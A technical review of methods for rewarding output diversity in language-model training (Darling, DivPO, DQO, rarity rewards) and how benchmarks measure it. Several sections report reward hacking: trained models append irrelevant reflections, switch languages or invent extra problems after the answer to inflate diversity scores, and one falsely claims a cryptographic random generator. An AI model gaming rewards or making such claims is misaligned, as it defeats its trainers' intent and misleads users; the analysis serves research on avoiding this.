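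With the same sampling budget, this method found a correct answer for 17.3% of problems, compared with 13.3% for branching at evenly spaced points and 12.0% for branching at high-entropy tokens. Token branching had a slightly higher embedding distance between alternative continuations (0.107 compared with 0.105), so choosing by embedding distance would have favored the method that found fewer correct answers.

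Yu and colleagues then used sentence branching during training. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average chance of at least one correct answer in many tries was 54.9%, compared with 48.2% for GRPO. For Qwen3-4B, the gain was smaller, from 58.3% to 60.4%. The full method also samples more on hard problems and adds a bonus for embedding distance, so the gains can't be attributed to sentence entropy alone. Sentence entropy is also still an average of token entropies, so a sentence with many possible phrasings will score high even if only one idea can sensibly come next.

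Semantic entropy is computed after grouping responses by meaning, so it measures $H(M)$ directly. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) combines it with token entropy in training. In principle, a bonus on $H(M)$ alone fixes the problem with the two equally rewarded ideas by giving each half of the probability, however many wordings it has.

The hard part is deciding what counts as a meaning. In mathematics the simplest choice is the final answer, but only one final answer is correct, and a policy that already finds it most of the time can raise $H(M)$ only by making more mistakes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so each problem has 999 wrong ones. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the best policy under a bonus of weight $\alpha$ gives the correct answer a probability of

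$$\frac{e^{1/\alpha}}{e^{1/\alpha} + 999}$$

This is 96% at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 13% at $\alpha = 0.2$. These weights are far larger than would work for a bonus on tokens, because a thousand answers are very few compared with the number of possible texts. But the bonus still rewards only errors. To reward a second route to the correct answer, it has to group responses by solution method, and it should count only correct ones.

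## Rewarding unusual word sequences or separate meanings

A training reward for diversity of content has to group responses by meaning for every prompt in every batch, so the grouping must be fast. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such a reward in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* and called the method Darling. They also trained the same models with a reward for unusual word sequences, which allows a direct comparison of the two rewards. They measured diversity of content mainly by counting semantic clusters on NoveltyBench.

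### How NoveltyBench counts clusters

NoveltyBench has 1,100 prompts. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 of them to have many good answers. Examples include requests to roll an imaginary 20-sided die or name a capital city in Africa. The other 1,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A model answers each prompt ten times at temperature 1. A classifier then sorts the ten answers into clusters, comparing each new answer with one member of every existing cluster.

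Across ten answers, GPT-4o averaged 2.88 clusters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. When asked five times for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid every time, while eight human writers named eight different cars. The models varied their answers more when each new request included the earlier answers and asked for a different one. The three models tested this way roughly matched the human writers.

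NoveltyBench also has a second score, utility, which takes quality into account. It assumes that a user asks for another answer with probability 0.8 each time and gains nothing from a repeat. Later answers therefore count for less, and the score is a weighted average over the ten answers:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{10} 0.8^{\,i-1}\, n_i\, u_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{10} 0.8^{\,i-1}}$$

Here $n_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ opens a new cluster and 0 otherwise, and $u_i$ is its quality from 1 to 10. Ten copies of a perfect answer score only 2.2. Llama-3.2-1B had the most clusters of the 20 models (6.74) but a utility of only 2.81, while Gemma 2 2B had 5.66 clusters and a utility of 4.63. Li and colleagues mainly use the number of clusters, because a policy could exploit the reward model that the utility score depends on, and they test quality on other benchmarks.

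Classifier errors also affect the count. NoveltyBench reports the classifier's accuracy as 79% in the main text and 71% in the appendix. If the classifier wrongly separated one in five pairs of equivalent answers, and its errors were independent, ten answers with the same content would form about two clusters on average. Actual errors are probably rarer for near-identical answers, but a score around 2 may mean almost no variety.

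### A reward for separate meanings

NoveltyBench's classifier handles at most 512 tokens, too few for many chatbot answers. Li and colleagues therefore trained ModernBERT, a network that handles up to 8,192 tokens, on the same human annotations. It agreed with human labels on 78% of 100 held-out pairs.

During training, the policy writes eight responses to each prompt. The diversity of response $y_i$ is the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning:

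$$\text{Div}(y_i) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d(y_i, y_j)$$

where $d$ is 1 if two responses belong to different clusters and 0 if they belong to the same one. (The paper's definition has these values the other way round, but its worked example requires this reading.) In the example, a model writes four short jokes about programming. Two of them play on the double meaning of "bug", and the other two share no idea with any other joke. Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three, so its diversity is 2/3. The remaining jokes differ from all three others and get 3/3.

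Darling multiplies this diversity by the quality reward $r$:

$$r_{\text{Darling}}(y_i) = r(y_i) \times \text{Div}(y_i)$$

If all four jokes have a quality of 1, their rewards are 2/3, 2/3, 1 and 1. The average is 5/6, so training makes the "bug" jokes less likely and the other two more likely. Paraphrasing a "bug" joke would not raise its reward, because the paraphrase would still belong to the same cluster.

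Li and colleagues chose multiplication mainly because the two scores have different scales, so adding them would require rescaling both and choosing a weight. Addition gave similar results when they tried it, with 5.23 clusters compared with 5.49 for multiplication. Multiplication has a clearer advantage when wrong answers have a reward of zero, because the product is then zero however unusual the answer is, while a sum would still include the diversity bonus.

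Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores leaves its preferences unchanged but changes the product of quality and diversity. For example, two responses with a quality of 1 and diversities of 1 and 0.5 receive rewards of 1 and 0.5. If their quality is −1 instead, they receive −1 and −0.5, so the more distinctive response gets the lower reward.

In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) raise another objection, that the product can rank a bad policy above a good one. Suppose answer A is correct, answer C is wrong, and the policy gives A with probability $p$. A correct answer earns the share of other answers that differ from it, which averages $1-p$, so the average reward is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for a policy that is right half the time and about 0.01 for one that is right 99% of the time.

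However, GRPO doesn't fully optimize this average, because it treats each response's reward as fixed and doesn't account for how making one answer more common lowers the diversity of the others. GX-Chen and colleagues criticize this as a bias in the training signal, but it helps in this example. C always gets zero reward and A gets some, so training keeps moving toward A, although the signal weakens as A becomes dominant.

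The problem returns when the worse answer earns partial credit. If A has quality 1 and C has quality $c$, their average rewards are $1-p$ and $cp$, which are equal at $p = 1/(1+c)$. With $c = 0.5$, training would settle on giving C a third of the time, even though it is half as good as A.

### Fewer meanings with the same variety of words

For the chatbot experiments, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with a reward model scoring quality. The table compares the starting models, versions trained on quality alone, and versions trained with Darling. The win rate is the share of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts on which GPT-4o rated the model's answer above GPT-4-turbo's, corrected for length.

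| Model | Training | Clusters in ten answers | Distinct-4 (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 5.28 | 93.9 | 31.9 |
| 8B | Quality only (GRPO) | 2.08 | 92.8 | 48.7 |
| 8B | Darling | 5.49 | 96.0 | 55.2 |
| 70B | None | 2.95 | 91.7 | 44.6 |
| 70B | Quality only (GRPO) | 2.31 | 94.6 | 73.3 |
| 70B | Darling | 4.26 | 95.3 | 80.4 |

Quality-only training cut the number of clusters in the 8B model's outputs by 61%, while distinct-4 fell by about one point. On the 70B model, the number of clusters also fell, but distinct-4 rose by almost three points. Someone tracking only distinct-4 would have missed the loss on the 8B model and seen an improvement on the 70B model.

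Li and colleagues describe distinct-4 as the average number of different four-word sequences, normalized by length, which could mean they computed it for each answer separately or for all ten together. If they computed it for each answer separately, it can't measure repetition between answers, which would explain why it didn't detect the collapse.

Darling kept the 8B model's variety roughly the same, with 5.49 clusters after training compared with 5.28 before. It raised the 70B model's count from 2.95 to 4.26.

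### Replacing meanings with four-word sequences

To test whether the classifier was necessary, Li and colleagues replaced it with a count of words. The diversity of a response became the share of its four-word sequences that appear in no other response to the same prompt:

$$\text{Div}_{\text{4-gram}}(y_i) = \frac{\text{four-word sequences found only in } y_i}{\text{all four-word sequences in } y_i}$$

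A response scores 1 if it shares no sequences with the others and 0 if it is made up entirely of shared sequences. Unlike distinct-4, this score gives each response its own value, so training can assign credit to individual responses.

The 8B model trained with this reward averaged 3.59 clusters, compared with 5.49 for Darling. Quality was about the same. The model trained with the word reward had a slightly lower length-corrected win rate (53.8% against 55.2%) and a slightly higher one on creative writing prompts from another benchmark, ArenaHard (71.9% against 68.8%, with margins of error of about three points).

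These runs also differ from the GRPO baseline in a second way. Li and colleagues dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation for both diversity rewards but kept it in the baseline. Their reason is that division magnifies noise when a reward model gives several responses nearly the same score. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50 become advantages of 0, +1.4, −1.4 and 0, as if the differences were large. They also trained each version the other way, which separates the two effects:

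| Reward | Clusters, with division | Clusters, without | Win rate, with division (%) | Win rate, without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 2.08 | 2.28 | 48.7 | 52.6 |
| Quality × four-word sequences | 2.79 | 3.59 | 48.5 | 53.8 |
| Quality × meaning | 3.35 | 5.49 | 51.6 | 55.2 |

The meaning reward led to 1.90 more clusters than the word reward without division, but only 0.56 more with division. Li and colleagues trained one model per setting, so the 0.56 gap could partly be due to chance.

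Division probably hurts the meaning reward more because it weakens that reward's strong signals. If seven of eight equally good responses share a meaning and one differs, the odd one has a diversity of 1 and the others 1/7. Without division, such a prompt influences training far more than one where the responses differ only by noise in the reward model, but division makes their influence about equal. Four-word sequences vary more evenly between responses, so the word reward has fewer strong signals.

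The table also only partly supports the paper's claim that rewarding diversity improves quality. Darling's win rate was 6.4 points above the GRPO baseline, but dropping the division gained 3.8 of those points without any diversity reward. On ArenaHard's creative writing prompts, training on quality alone without the division scored 68.1%, nearly the same as Darling's 68.8%.

The drop in clusters under quality-only training doesn't depend on the division. Without it, the 8B model's cluster count still fell from 5.28 to 2.28, while distinct-4 rose from 93.9 to 94.1.

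### Comments after the answer

In mathematics, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 problems, with a quality reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. NoveltyBench's annotations don't cover mathematics, so they trained another classifier. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to label pairs of solutions as using the same strategy or different ones, then trained a smaller network to predict these labels. The classifier matched Llama's labels on 89% of 200 held-out examples, although nobody seems to have checked those labels against human judgment. The labeling instructions also allowed two solutions with the same general approach to count as different if they differed in crucial intermediate steps.

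The table shows averages over four competition benchmarks.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.32 | 50.17 |
| Quality only (GRPO) | 23.40 | 53.42 |
| Quality × four-word sequences | 22.49 | 54.46 |
| Darling | 26.91 | 61.04 |

On average, the word reward made the model slightly less accurate on one try and slightly more likely to succeed within 128 tries. The的second result depends on giving all four benchmarks the same weight, although three have 30 problems each and OlympiadBench has 675. The word reward raised pass@128 on two of the small benchmarks but lowered it on the third and on OlympiadBench (from 70.4 to 67.5). If every problem counts equally, pass@128 falls from 67.7 under quality-only training to 65.4 with the word reward, while Darling reaches 72.3.

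Dividing by the standard deviation made almost no difference to quality-only training in mathematics, probably because mathematical rewards are exact, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between Darling and GRPO here. Darling also outperformed GRPO on a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, with an average pass@128 of 70.2 compared with 60.0. This is good evidence that the meaning reward improved the search for answers, but it doesn't show that the model used more methods, since pass@k can rise while the range of solution methods narrows.

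Li and colleagues often found text in another language or remarks about the problem's difficulty in solutions from the model trained with the word reward. In the example they print, the model solves a problem in three-dimensional geometry, gives its final answer, 8, and then continues under a series of headings with text that doesn't help solve the problem. It calls its choice of which wall should be which axis "fuzzy", describes what it learned, predicts what similar problems might look like, and rates the difficulty as somewhere between easy and hard.

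The formula rewards such comments. Suppose a correct solution contains 200 four-word sequences and 60 of them appear in no other response, so its diversity is 0.30. If the model adds a reflection with another 200 sequences, all unique, the diversity rises to 260/400, or 0.65. The reward more than doubles, although the solution hasn't changed. Switching languages is just as effective, because a passage in Spanish shares almost no four-word sequences with seven solutions in English.

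Multiplying by quality doesn't prevent this exploit, because the answer is still correct and text after it doesn't affect the outcome reward. In the chatbot experiments, the reward model scored the whole response and could penalize irrelevant text, which may be why the word reward didn't visibly reduce quality. Darling's mathematics classifier is also harder to exploit this way, since a comment after the answer doesn't change the strategy.

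*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tries to block such exploits directly. It gives diversity credit only to responses above a quality threshold that depends on the prompt, and it penalizes excessive length, answers in the wrong language and broken formatting. These penalties would discourage the language switching in Li and colleagues' experiment and reduce the reward for long comments. A short, well-written but irrelevant comment might still be rewarded if the quality score doesn't penalize it.

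### The same annotations in training and testing

The classifier that rewarded Darling and the one that counted its clusters were trained on the same human annotations. If those annotations lead both classifiers to make the same mistakes, the policy can learn to exploit those mistakes and score well on the benchmark without producing more varied outputs. The word reward had no such advantage, so its 3.59 clusters and Darling's 5.49 aren't strictly comparable. Darling and the benchmark also share an author, Yiming Zhang, and Darling's training prompts came from the same collection as most of the benchmark's.

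Li and colleagues' examples show both a real gain and a possible exploit. A user shopping for a leather wallet asks for one store and says that no reasoning is needed. Before training, the 70B model answers "Amazon" four times. After training with Darling, it names Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each followed by a long explanation. Naming three stores instead of one is the gain, but Li and colleagues also describe the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because their reasons differ, even though the user had said that no reasoning was needed.

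Another prompt is a request for a number between 1 and 100. The original model's four answers are all 53, while the Darling model's are 53, 73, 67 and 53. The Darling model also adds explanations, three of which include the claim that it used a cryptographically strong random number generator, which a model that only writes text does not have. Explanations like these give the classifier more text in which two responses with the same number can differ.

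The two classifiers are different networks, so a quirk of either one is harder to exploit, but this doesn't help with mistakes that come from the labels. The mathematics results offer some independent support because pass@k uses neither NoveltyBench nor its annotations, but those experiments used a different classifier on a different task. *Creative Priming* (2026), a later paper, keeps the overlap by training Darling as a baseline with the ModernBERT classifier and counting clusters with NoveltyBench's.

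The objection matters least for quality-only training. Neither classifier supplied a reward during that training, so it did not encourage the model to exploit their mistakes. The model's drop from 5.28 to 2.08 clusters is therefore more trustworthy than Darling's lead.

A better test of the lead would have people group the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Another option is a measure built on different principles, such as *GENIE* (2026), which uses prompt-specific questions to identify features of creative texts. Its score stays stable when someone only paraphrases a text. The paper also found that existing measures of creativity, diversity and novelty either changed with wording or captured irrelevant properties, which is another reason not to rely on one classifier.

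### Choosing unusual examples with DivPO

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that preference tuning can promote diversity by changing only the pairs of answers used in training, while keeping DPO's training objective. Ordinary DPO usually trains the model to prefer the answer with the highest quality score over the one with the lowest. The paper's method, DivPO, samples many answers to a prompt, forms a high-quality group and a low-quality group, and trains the model to prefer the most unusual high-quality answer over the most typical low-quality one.

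A setting $\rho$ controls the size of the groups. If scores run from 0 to 10 and $\rho$ is 30%, answers above 7 are in the high group and those below 3 are in the low group. When $\rho$ is 0%, the method is the same as DPO.

Lanchantin and colleagues tried three definitions of "unusual": low probability under the model, use of rare words, and a judge model's assessment. Only the third is meant to measure meaning directly. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated fictional people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. It named more than 10% of them Astrid. The table shows the number of different values as a percentage of valid outputs.

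| Training | First name | City | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| DPO, on fresh outputs | 11.6 | 3.2 | 10.8 |
| DivPO with rare words, on fresh outputs | 52.0 | 45.4 | 65.0 |

The quality score was 0.141 both before training and after DivPO. Here a reward for rare words did produce more varied content, because each field holds little more than a name or a short phrase, so a different word usually gives a different fact about the person, such as another city. But "software engineer" and "software developer" would count as two occupations even though they mean nearly the same thing.

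The evidence for stories is weaker. Lanchantin and colleagues had models list five words that could appear in a story with a given title. DivPO produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but quality was 6.4% lower. They describe this in the abstract as an increase in story diversity. When the original Llama model expanded the lists into one-paragraph stories, the increase in distinct words was only about 15% at the same setting.

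For the title "The Eyes of the World", sixteen lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, the most common being "witness" and "global". Lists from the DivPO model contained 58. Some of these, such as "prophecy" and "amulet", suggest new story elements, but "enigmatic", "mysterious" and "inscrutable" are near-synonyms. The number of different words rose by 35.1% over the original model when "unusual" was defined by probability, 15.7% when it was defined by word rarity, and 2% when a judge decided. But the test counts different words, so it favors methods that select for unusual wording, and a judge that selected for different meanings could have succeeded without scoring well.

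In Darling's comparison on the 8B chatbot, DivPO kept 4.34 meaning clusters, about twice as many as quality-only GRPO, but had a lower win rate (43.5% against 48.7%). DivPO may have preserved some of this variety simply because it changed the model less.

### Rewarding unlikely answers

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, measure rarity by the model's own probabilities. They used GRPO to train a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The training made common correct proofs more likely but almost never did so for the rarest ones. As a result, the model did better than before this training when it had a few tries per theorem, but worse when it had hundreds.

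Rare solutions matter most on hard problems. A model that solves a theorem once in 512 attempts on average has a 63% chance of at least one success in 512 attempts. Making its correct proofs 20% more likely raises that chance to 70%. The same improvement on a theorem that the model already solves half the time makes almost no difference over 512 attempts.

He and colleagues therefore reduce the reward for correct proofs that the model was already likely to write:

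$$r_i = R_i\left(1 - 0.25 \cdot \frac{G - \text{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

$R_i$ is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for an incorrect one, $G$ is the number of attempts, and rank 1 is the most probable attempt. With 32 attempts, a correct proof gets a reward of 0.76 if it is the most probable attempt and 1 if it is the least probable, while an incorrect proof gets 0 at any rank.

During one pass through 9,600 training theorems, the untrained model solved 7,707, the model trained with ordinary GRPO solved 7,860, and the best version with the new rarity reward solved 8,065. That version also used a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model and took two training steps per batch instead of one. With those two changes but no rarity reward, the model solved 8,008, so most of the gain over GRPO didn't require the reward. The stronger penalty alone did not substantially improve results on held-out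 theorems.

The number of different proofs fell early in training and later recovered, but kept falling in the other versions. He et al. interpret this as preserving a broad range of strategies, but the number of different proofs doesn't show how many strategies they use.

A text's probability is a poor guide to how rare its meaning is, because it measures only that exact wording. Suppose a model can express a common idea in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of 0.0005, and a rare idea in only one way, with a probability of 0.01. The model produces the common idea 50 times as often, but each of its wordings is 20 times less likely than the rare idea's. A reward for unlikely answers would therefore favor the common idea. It would also tend to favor long answers, since every additional token lowers the probability of the whole text.

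Li and colleagues included this method in their chatbot comparison. On the 70B model, it nearly matched Darling on distinct-4 (95.2 against 95.3) but produced fewer clusters (3.15 against 4.26). On the 8B model, it averaged 3.53 clusters, far fewer than Darling's 5.49 but slightly more than the meaning reward's 3.35 with division by the standard deviation. The original method from He and colleagues includes that division. If Li and colleagues kept it, the two rewards did about equally well under the same conditions, and much of Darling's advantage over this method on the 8B model came from removing the division.

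## Rewarding distance between embeddings

A classifier that sorts responses by meaning needs labeled examples, and Li and colleagues had to train a second classifier when they moved from chatbot answers to mathematics. An embedding model can be used without task-specific training and gives a graded distance between responses instead of a yes or no. Chen and colleagues based the training reward in their method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), on such distances. DQO rewards a policy when the embeddings of its responses to the same prompt point in many directions.

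### Volume and average distance

The policy writes $k$ responses to each prompt, four by default, and an embedding model turns each one into a vector of length 1. DQO puts the cosines between these vectors into a $k \times k$ matrix $L$ and computes its determinant. Geometrically, this is the squared volume of the slanted box that has the vectors as its edges. For two responses with cosine $c$, the box is a parallelogram, and

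$$\det L = \det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & c \\ c & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - c^2$$

Two identical responses score 0 because their embeddings coincide, so the parallelogram they form has no area. Two near-paraphrases with a cosine of 0.9 score 0.19. The score rises to 0.75 at a cosine of 0.5 and to 1 when the embeddings are at right angles.

The training objective adds the logarithm of this score to the quality rewards:

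$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x,y_i) + \alpha \log \det L\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}$$

When $\alpha = \beta$, the best policy samples a group of responses with probability proportional to the squared volume of the box their vectors span. Each vector gets longer as the quality of its response rises, so a better response adds more volume, but only if its vector points in a different direction from the others. If two pairs are equally likely under the reference model, and one has a cosine of 0.9 and the other a cosine of 0, the policy makes them equally probable only if the first pair's total reward is higher by $\alpha \ln(1/0.19)$, or about $1.66\alpha$.

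The logarithm falls to minus infinity when two responses coincide, which made training unstable. Chen and colleagues therefore add the identity matrix $I$ and use $\det(L + I)$. For two responses this is $4 - c^2$, so its logarithm runs only from 1.10 for identical responses to 1.39 for unrelated ones. They also credit each response with its own contribution:

$$\alpha \log \frac{\det(L + I)}{\det(L_{-i} + I)}$$

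where $L_{-i}$ is the matrix without response $i$. If two of three responses are identical and the third is unrelated to them, the third gets $0.69\alpha$ and each duplicate $0.41\alpha$. *Forty Shades of Blue* criticizes DQO for giving every response in a group the same reward. That is true of the objective $J$ but not of this practical version.

A simpler reward would be the average distance over all pairs. Chen and colleagues reject it because a policy can satisfy it with a few tight clusters. Four responses are enough to show the problem:

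| Four responses | Average distance | $\det L$ | $\det(L+I)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of duplicates, at right angles to each other | 0.67 | 0 | 9 |
| Four different answers, every cosine 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 13.1 |

Four of the six pairs in the first set contain one answer from each cluster, and their large distances raise the average enough to make up for the duplicates. The determinant is 0 because a duplicate adds no new direction. This flaw in average distance matters only when the policy can find few answers that are far apart. Four mutually unrelated answers would have an average distance of 1 and score higher than both sets on every measure.

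Both scores use the same cosines, so if an embedding model places responses far apart when they differ in wording but not in meaning, the determinant can't correct the error. Rewarding the determinant can only spread the responses more evenly through the embedding space.

### Recommending a city

In their clearest experiment, Chen and colleagues asked models to name one city to visit and give a short reason. They used GRPO to train one model on quality alone, one on quality plus average distance, and one on quality plus the determinant, then sampled each model 100 times. The last column shows the chance that two answers name different cities, calculated from the counts.

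| Training reward | Cities named | Chance of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 6% |
| With average distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 62% |
| With determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each | 71% |

This is a gain in content, since rewording a recommendation for Tokyo cannot turn it into one for Hanoi. Most of the gain came from rewarding distance at all. The determinant produced eleven cities and average distance produced four, but seven of the eleven appeared only once, so a user who asks twice would notice little difference between the two models.

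New Orleans and Asheville dominate under average distance, which fits the prediction about clusters. This doesn't prove the prediction, because both cities are in the American South and their embeddings may not be especially far apart.

Other methods deal with clusters differently. MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, pays each response for its distance to the nearest other response:

$$d_i = \min_{j \neq i} \frac{1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)}{2}$$

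Under this rule, all four responses in the two duplicate pairs score zero, and one outlier can't raise the other responses' scores. *SetPO* (2026) estimates how crowded the region around a response is from its average similarity to the policy's other outputs, and favors responses in the least crowded regions.

MoDA also gives each of the six responses in a training group its own instruction, such as "You are role 3", with no description of the role. The policy learns to answer differently in each role, and without the instruction it gives an ordinary single answer. Asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the model before training. Some of that gain may come from the role instructions, since they vary the prompt. The paper also reports an average embedding distance 76% higher than DivPO's, but this is weaker evidence because MoDA's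 training rewarded embedding distance.

### A second problem after the answer

Chen and colleagues first combined the determinant with an outcome reward on grade-school mathematics. In one problem, Gretchen has 70 gold coins and 30 fewer silver ones. The trained model correctly answered that she has 110 coins, then posed a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5 and started to solve it.

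Models add unrelated problems to their solutions because doing so raises the reward. Suppose two responses contain the same solution, so their cosine is 1. Each then adds a different unrelated problem. If the embedding of the longer text is an equal mix of solution and addition, the cosine falls to 0.5 and $\det L$ rises from 0 to 0.75. The additions don't affect whether the answer is marked correct, because the program that checks it doesn't process anything after it.

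Li and colleagues' reward for unusual four-word sequences had the same loophole, so replacing word counts with embeddings doesn't close it.

Chen and colleagues tried to block the exploit by multiplying the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the prompt and response embeddings, but the model learned to get around this. In one response, it correctly calculated that Bobby spends five hours a week on lunches and breaks, then invented and solved a second problem about Bobby's dog, which is on a diet and needs a walk after every meal.

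A rough calculation shows that the fix changes little. Suppose the solution alone has a cosine of 0.8 with the prompt. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text lowers this by about 29%, to 0.57. In a group of two, it also raises the response's own contribution to the diversity term by 55%, from $0.41\alpha$ to $0.63\alpha$. Even an unrelated addition therefore raises the reward slightly, and one that mentions Bobby lowers the similarity less.

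The exploit disappeared when a reward model scored the whole response. An irrelevant second problem makes the response worse, so the policy loses quality reward for adding the text that increases diversity. Chen and colleagues used this setup for all their main results, including those in mathematics. They acknowledge a limitation, which is that DQO isn't safe to use with outcome rewards, though developers who train reasoning models usually prefer these because they are simple and effective.

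Another option would be to embed only the text up to the final answer. That would stop padding after the answer, but a policy could put it before the answer instead.

### When diversity outweighs quality

Scoring the whole response helps only while quality has enough weight. Chen and colleagues tested this by shrinking the identity matrix in the determinant, using $\det(L + \gamma I)$ with $\gamma$ below 1. On Dolly, the set of everyday instructions, they got these results with ten responses per prompt:

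| $\gamma$ | Distinct-1 | Distinct-4 | Quality of one response | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 6.56 | 8.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 6.72 | 8.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 3.44 | 6.38 |

At $\gamma = 0.1$, distinct-1 doubled and quality fell by almost half. Even the best of ten responses was much worse than before, so the added variety did not come from good answers the model had previously missed. This run would have ranked best if judged only by distinct-1 and distinct-4.

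The coefficient $\gamma$ on the identity matrix sets how much a policy can gain by making its responses less similar. With four responses, going from identical to unrelated raises $\log\det(L + \gamma I)$ by 1.16 at $\gamma = 1$ and by 5.88 at $\gamma = 0.1$. Chen and colleagues scale the quality rewards so that the highest is about 1, so four excellent responses earn about 4 in total. At $\gamma = 0.1$, a policy can therefore gain more by making four responses unrelated than by making them good. Halving $\alpha$ at this setting brought quality back up to 6.04, as one would expect.

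The small improvement at $\gamma = 0.5$ is uncertain because the paper elsewhere reports the quality of the default setting as 5.92 instead of 6.56, a discrepancy four times as large as the improvement. The discrepancy is too small to explain the drop to 3.44.

Performance on mathematics degraded less. On GSM8K, the same change to $\gamma = 0.1$ lowered accuracy on one try from 76.3% to 73.3% but raised the chance of at least one correct answer in ten tries from 91.2% to 93.9%. When Chen and colleagues also doubled $\alpha$, accuracy on one try dropped to 63.5% and the advantage over ten tries disappeared.

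### Word counts, a judge and 18 prompts

Chen and colleagues criticize earlier training methods for varying words instead of meanings, but they evaluate DQO largely on wording, using distinct-n, self-BLEU and self-ROUGE, an overlap score similar to self-BLEU that comes from summarization research. On all four tasks (everyday instructions, mathematics, news summaries and short stories), a model trained with DQO produced more varied outputs by these measures than one trained on quality alone.

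The GSM8K results show that such scores are a poor guide to how often a model finds a correct answer. A baseline from He and colleagues that rewards unlikely answers had a distinct-4 of 0.86, about twice DQO's 0.42. But it found a correct answer within ten tries on only 80.4% of problems, compared with 91.2% for DQO and 87.9% for training on quality alone.

The best-of-ten results are better evidence for DQO. On Dolly, the best of ten DQO responses scored 8.74, compared with 8.39 for training on quality alone, and DQO's single responses were slightly better too. The token-entropy baseline narrowly beat DQO on mathematics over ten tries but did much worse on Dolly.

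To assess content more directly, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini files of responses from both models and asked it to score the diversity of each from 0 to 1. In the printed examples, DQO scored 0.5 to the baseline's 0.2 on mathematics, and 0.8 to 0.4 on the other three tasks. The judge's explanations mix form with content, citing DQO's more varied formatting and humorous tone on Dolly and openings such as "Let's denote" in mathematics. Its score is better supported on stories, where the baseline's mostly begin with an older woman pausing, while DQO's introduce people with different professions. Some of DQO's stories might still count as the same story under NoveltyBench's stricter standard.

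The human evaluation covered only 18 prompts. For each prompt, participants compared four responses from each model and scored the comparison from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning that DQO's set was more diverse and 0.5 meaning no preference. Their scores averaged 0.66, with DQO ahead on 17 prompts and tied on one. The judge model's scores averaged 0.67. Chen and colleagues describe the two sets of scores as highly correlated, but the 18 published pairs have a correlation of only about 0.4. Both sets favored DQO overall, but they agreed much less on which prompts showed the largest difference. Participants rated diversity in general, which mixes form with content.

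### Models in conversation

DQO at least includes a quality reward. Kong and colleagues tried an embedding reward without one, as part of their study of conversing models.

Kong and colleagues' ordinary conversations show the problem that the reward was supposed to solve. Groups of three copies of a model talked for 1,000 rounds, with three runs for each of five models. Because a running count of different words can't fall, they compared its growth with the growth expected from random draws from the same conversation's word frequencies. During the last 200 rounds, the conversations added 0.70 new words per 100, twice the expected 0.35.

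Meanwhile, the range of topics shrank. Kong and colleagues used a topic model, which infers topics from words that tend to occur together, to calculate the effective number of topics in each stretch of ten rounds. This number fell from 2.38 in the first 100 rounds to 1.65 in the last 100, and the share of the leading topic rose from 71% to 84%. The result doesn't depend on embeddings, and it held for every number of topics they set in the model, from 10 to 50.

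In a separate comparison on six topics, Reddit discussions moved 0.14 further from their starting point in embedding distance than model continuations did. Adjusting for the number of participants reduced the gap only to 0.13.

To counter the convergence, Kong and colleagues trained Qwen-7B with a version of GRPO while it conversed, in three runs of 200 rounds. At every step the policy wrote six candidate replies, and each candidate $j$ earned

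$$r_j = 0.7 \log(1 - s_{\text{recent},j} + \varepsilon) + 0.3 \log(1 - s_{\text{anchor},j} + \varepsilon)$$

Here $s_{\text{recent}}$ is the reply's similarity to the previous two rounds and to the other copies' replies in the current round, $s_{\text{anchor}}$ is its similarity to the first three rounds, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. A reply with a similarity of 0.9 on both measures gets about −2.3, and an unrelated reply gets about 0.

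The table shows how much the reward changed the average embedding distance, compared with untrained Qwen-7B.

| Distance measured | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| From rounds 1–10 of the same run | +0.403 | 0.00004 |
| From rounds 11–20 of the same run | +0.094 | 0.34 |
| Between separate runs | +0.259 | 0.0003 |

The p-values are rough because each condition had only three runs, but the changes in the first and third rows are very large. Vocabulary, however, levelled off early. Judged by the scores alone, the reward made content more varied with fewer new words, which is the reverse of the usual failure.

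The content of the transcripts was worthless. One run filled up with variants of "next step" in English and Chinese, mixed with scraps of code. Another repeated the word "mathematical" among strings of symbols. Vocabulary stopped growing because each run reused a small set of fragments, and the distance between runs grew because those fragments differed from run to run.

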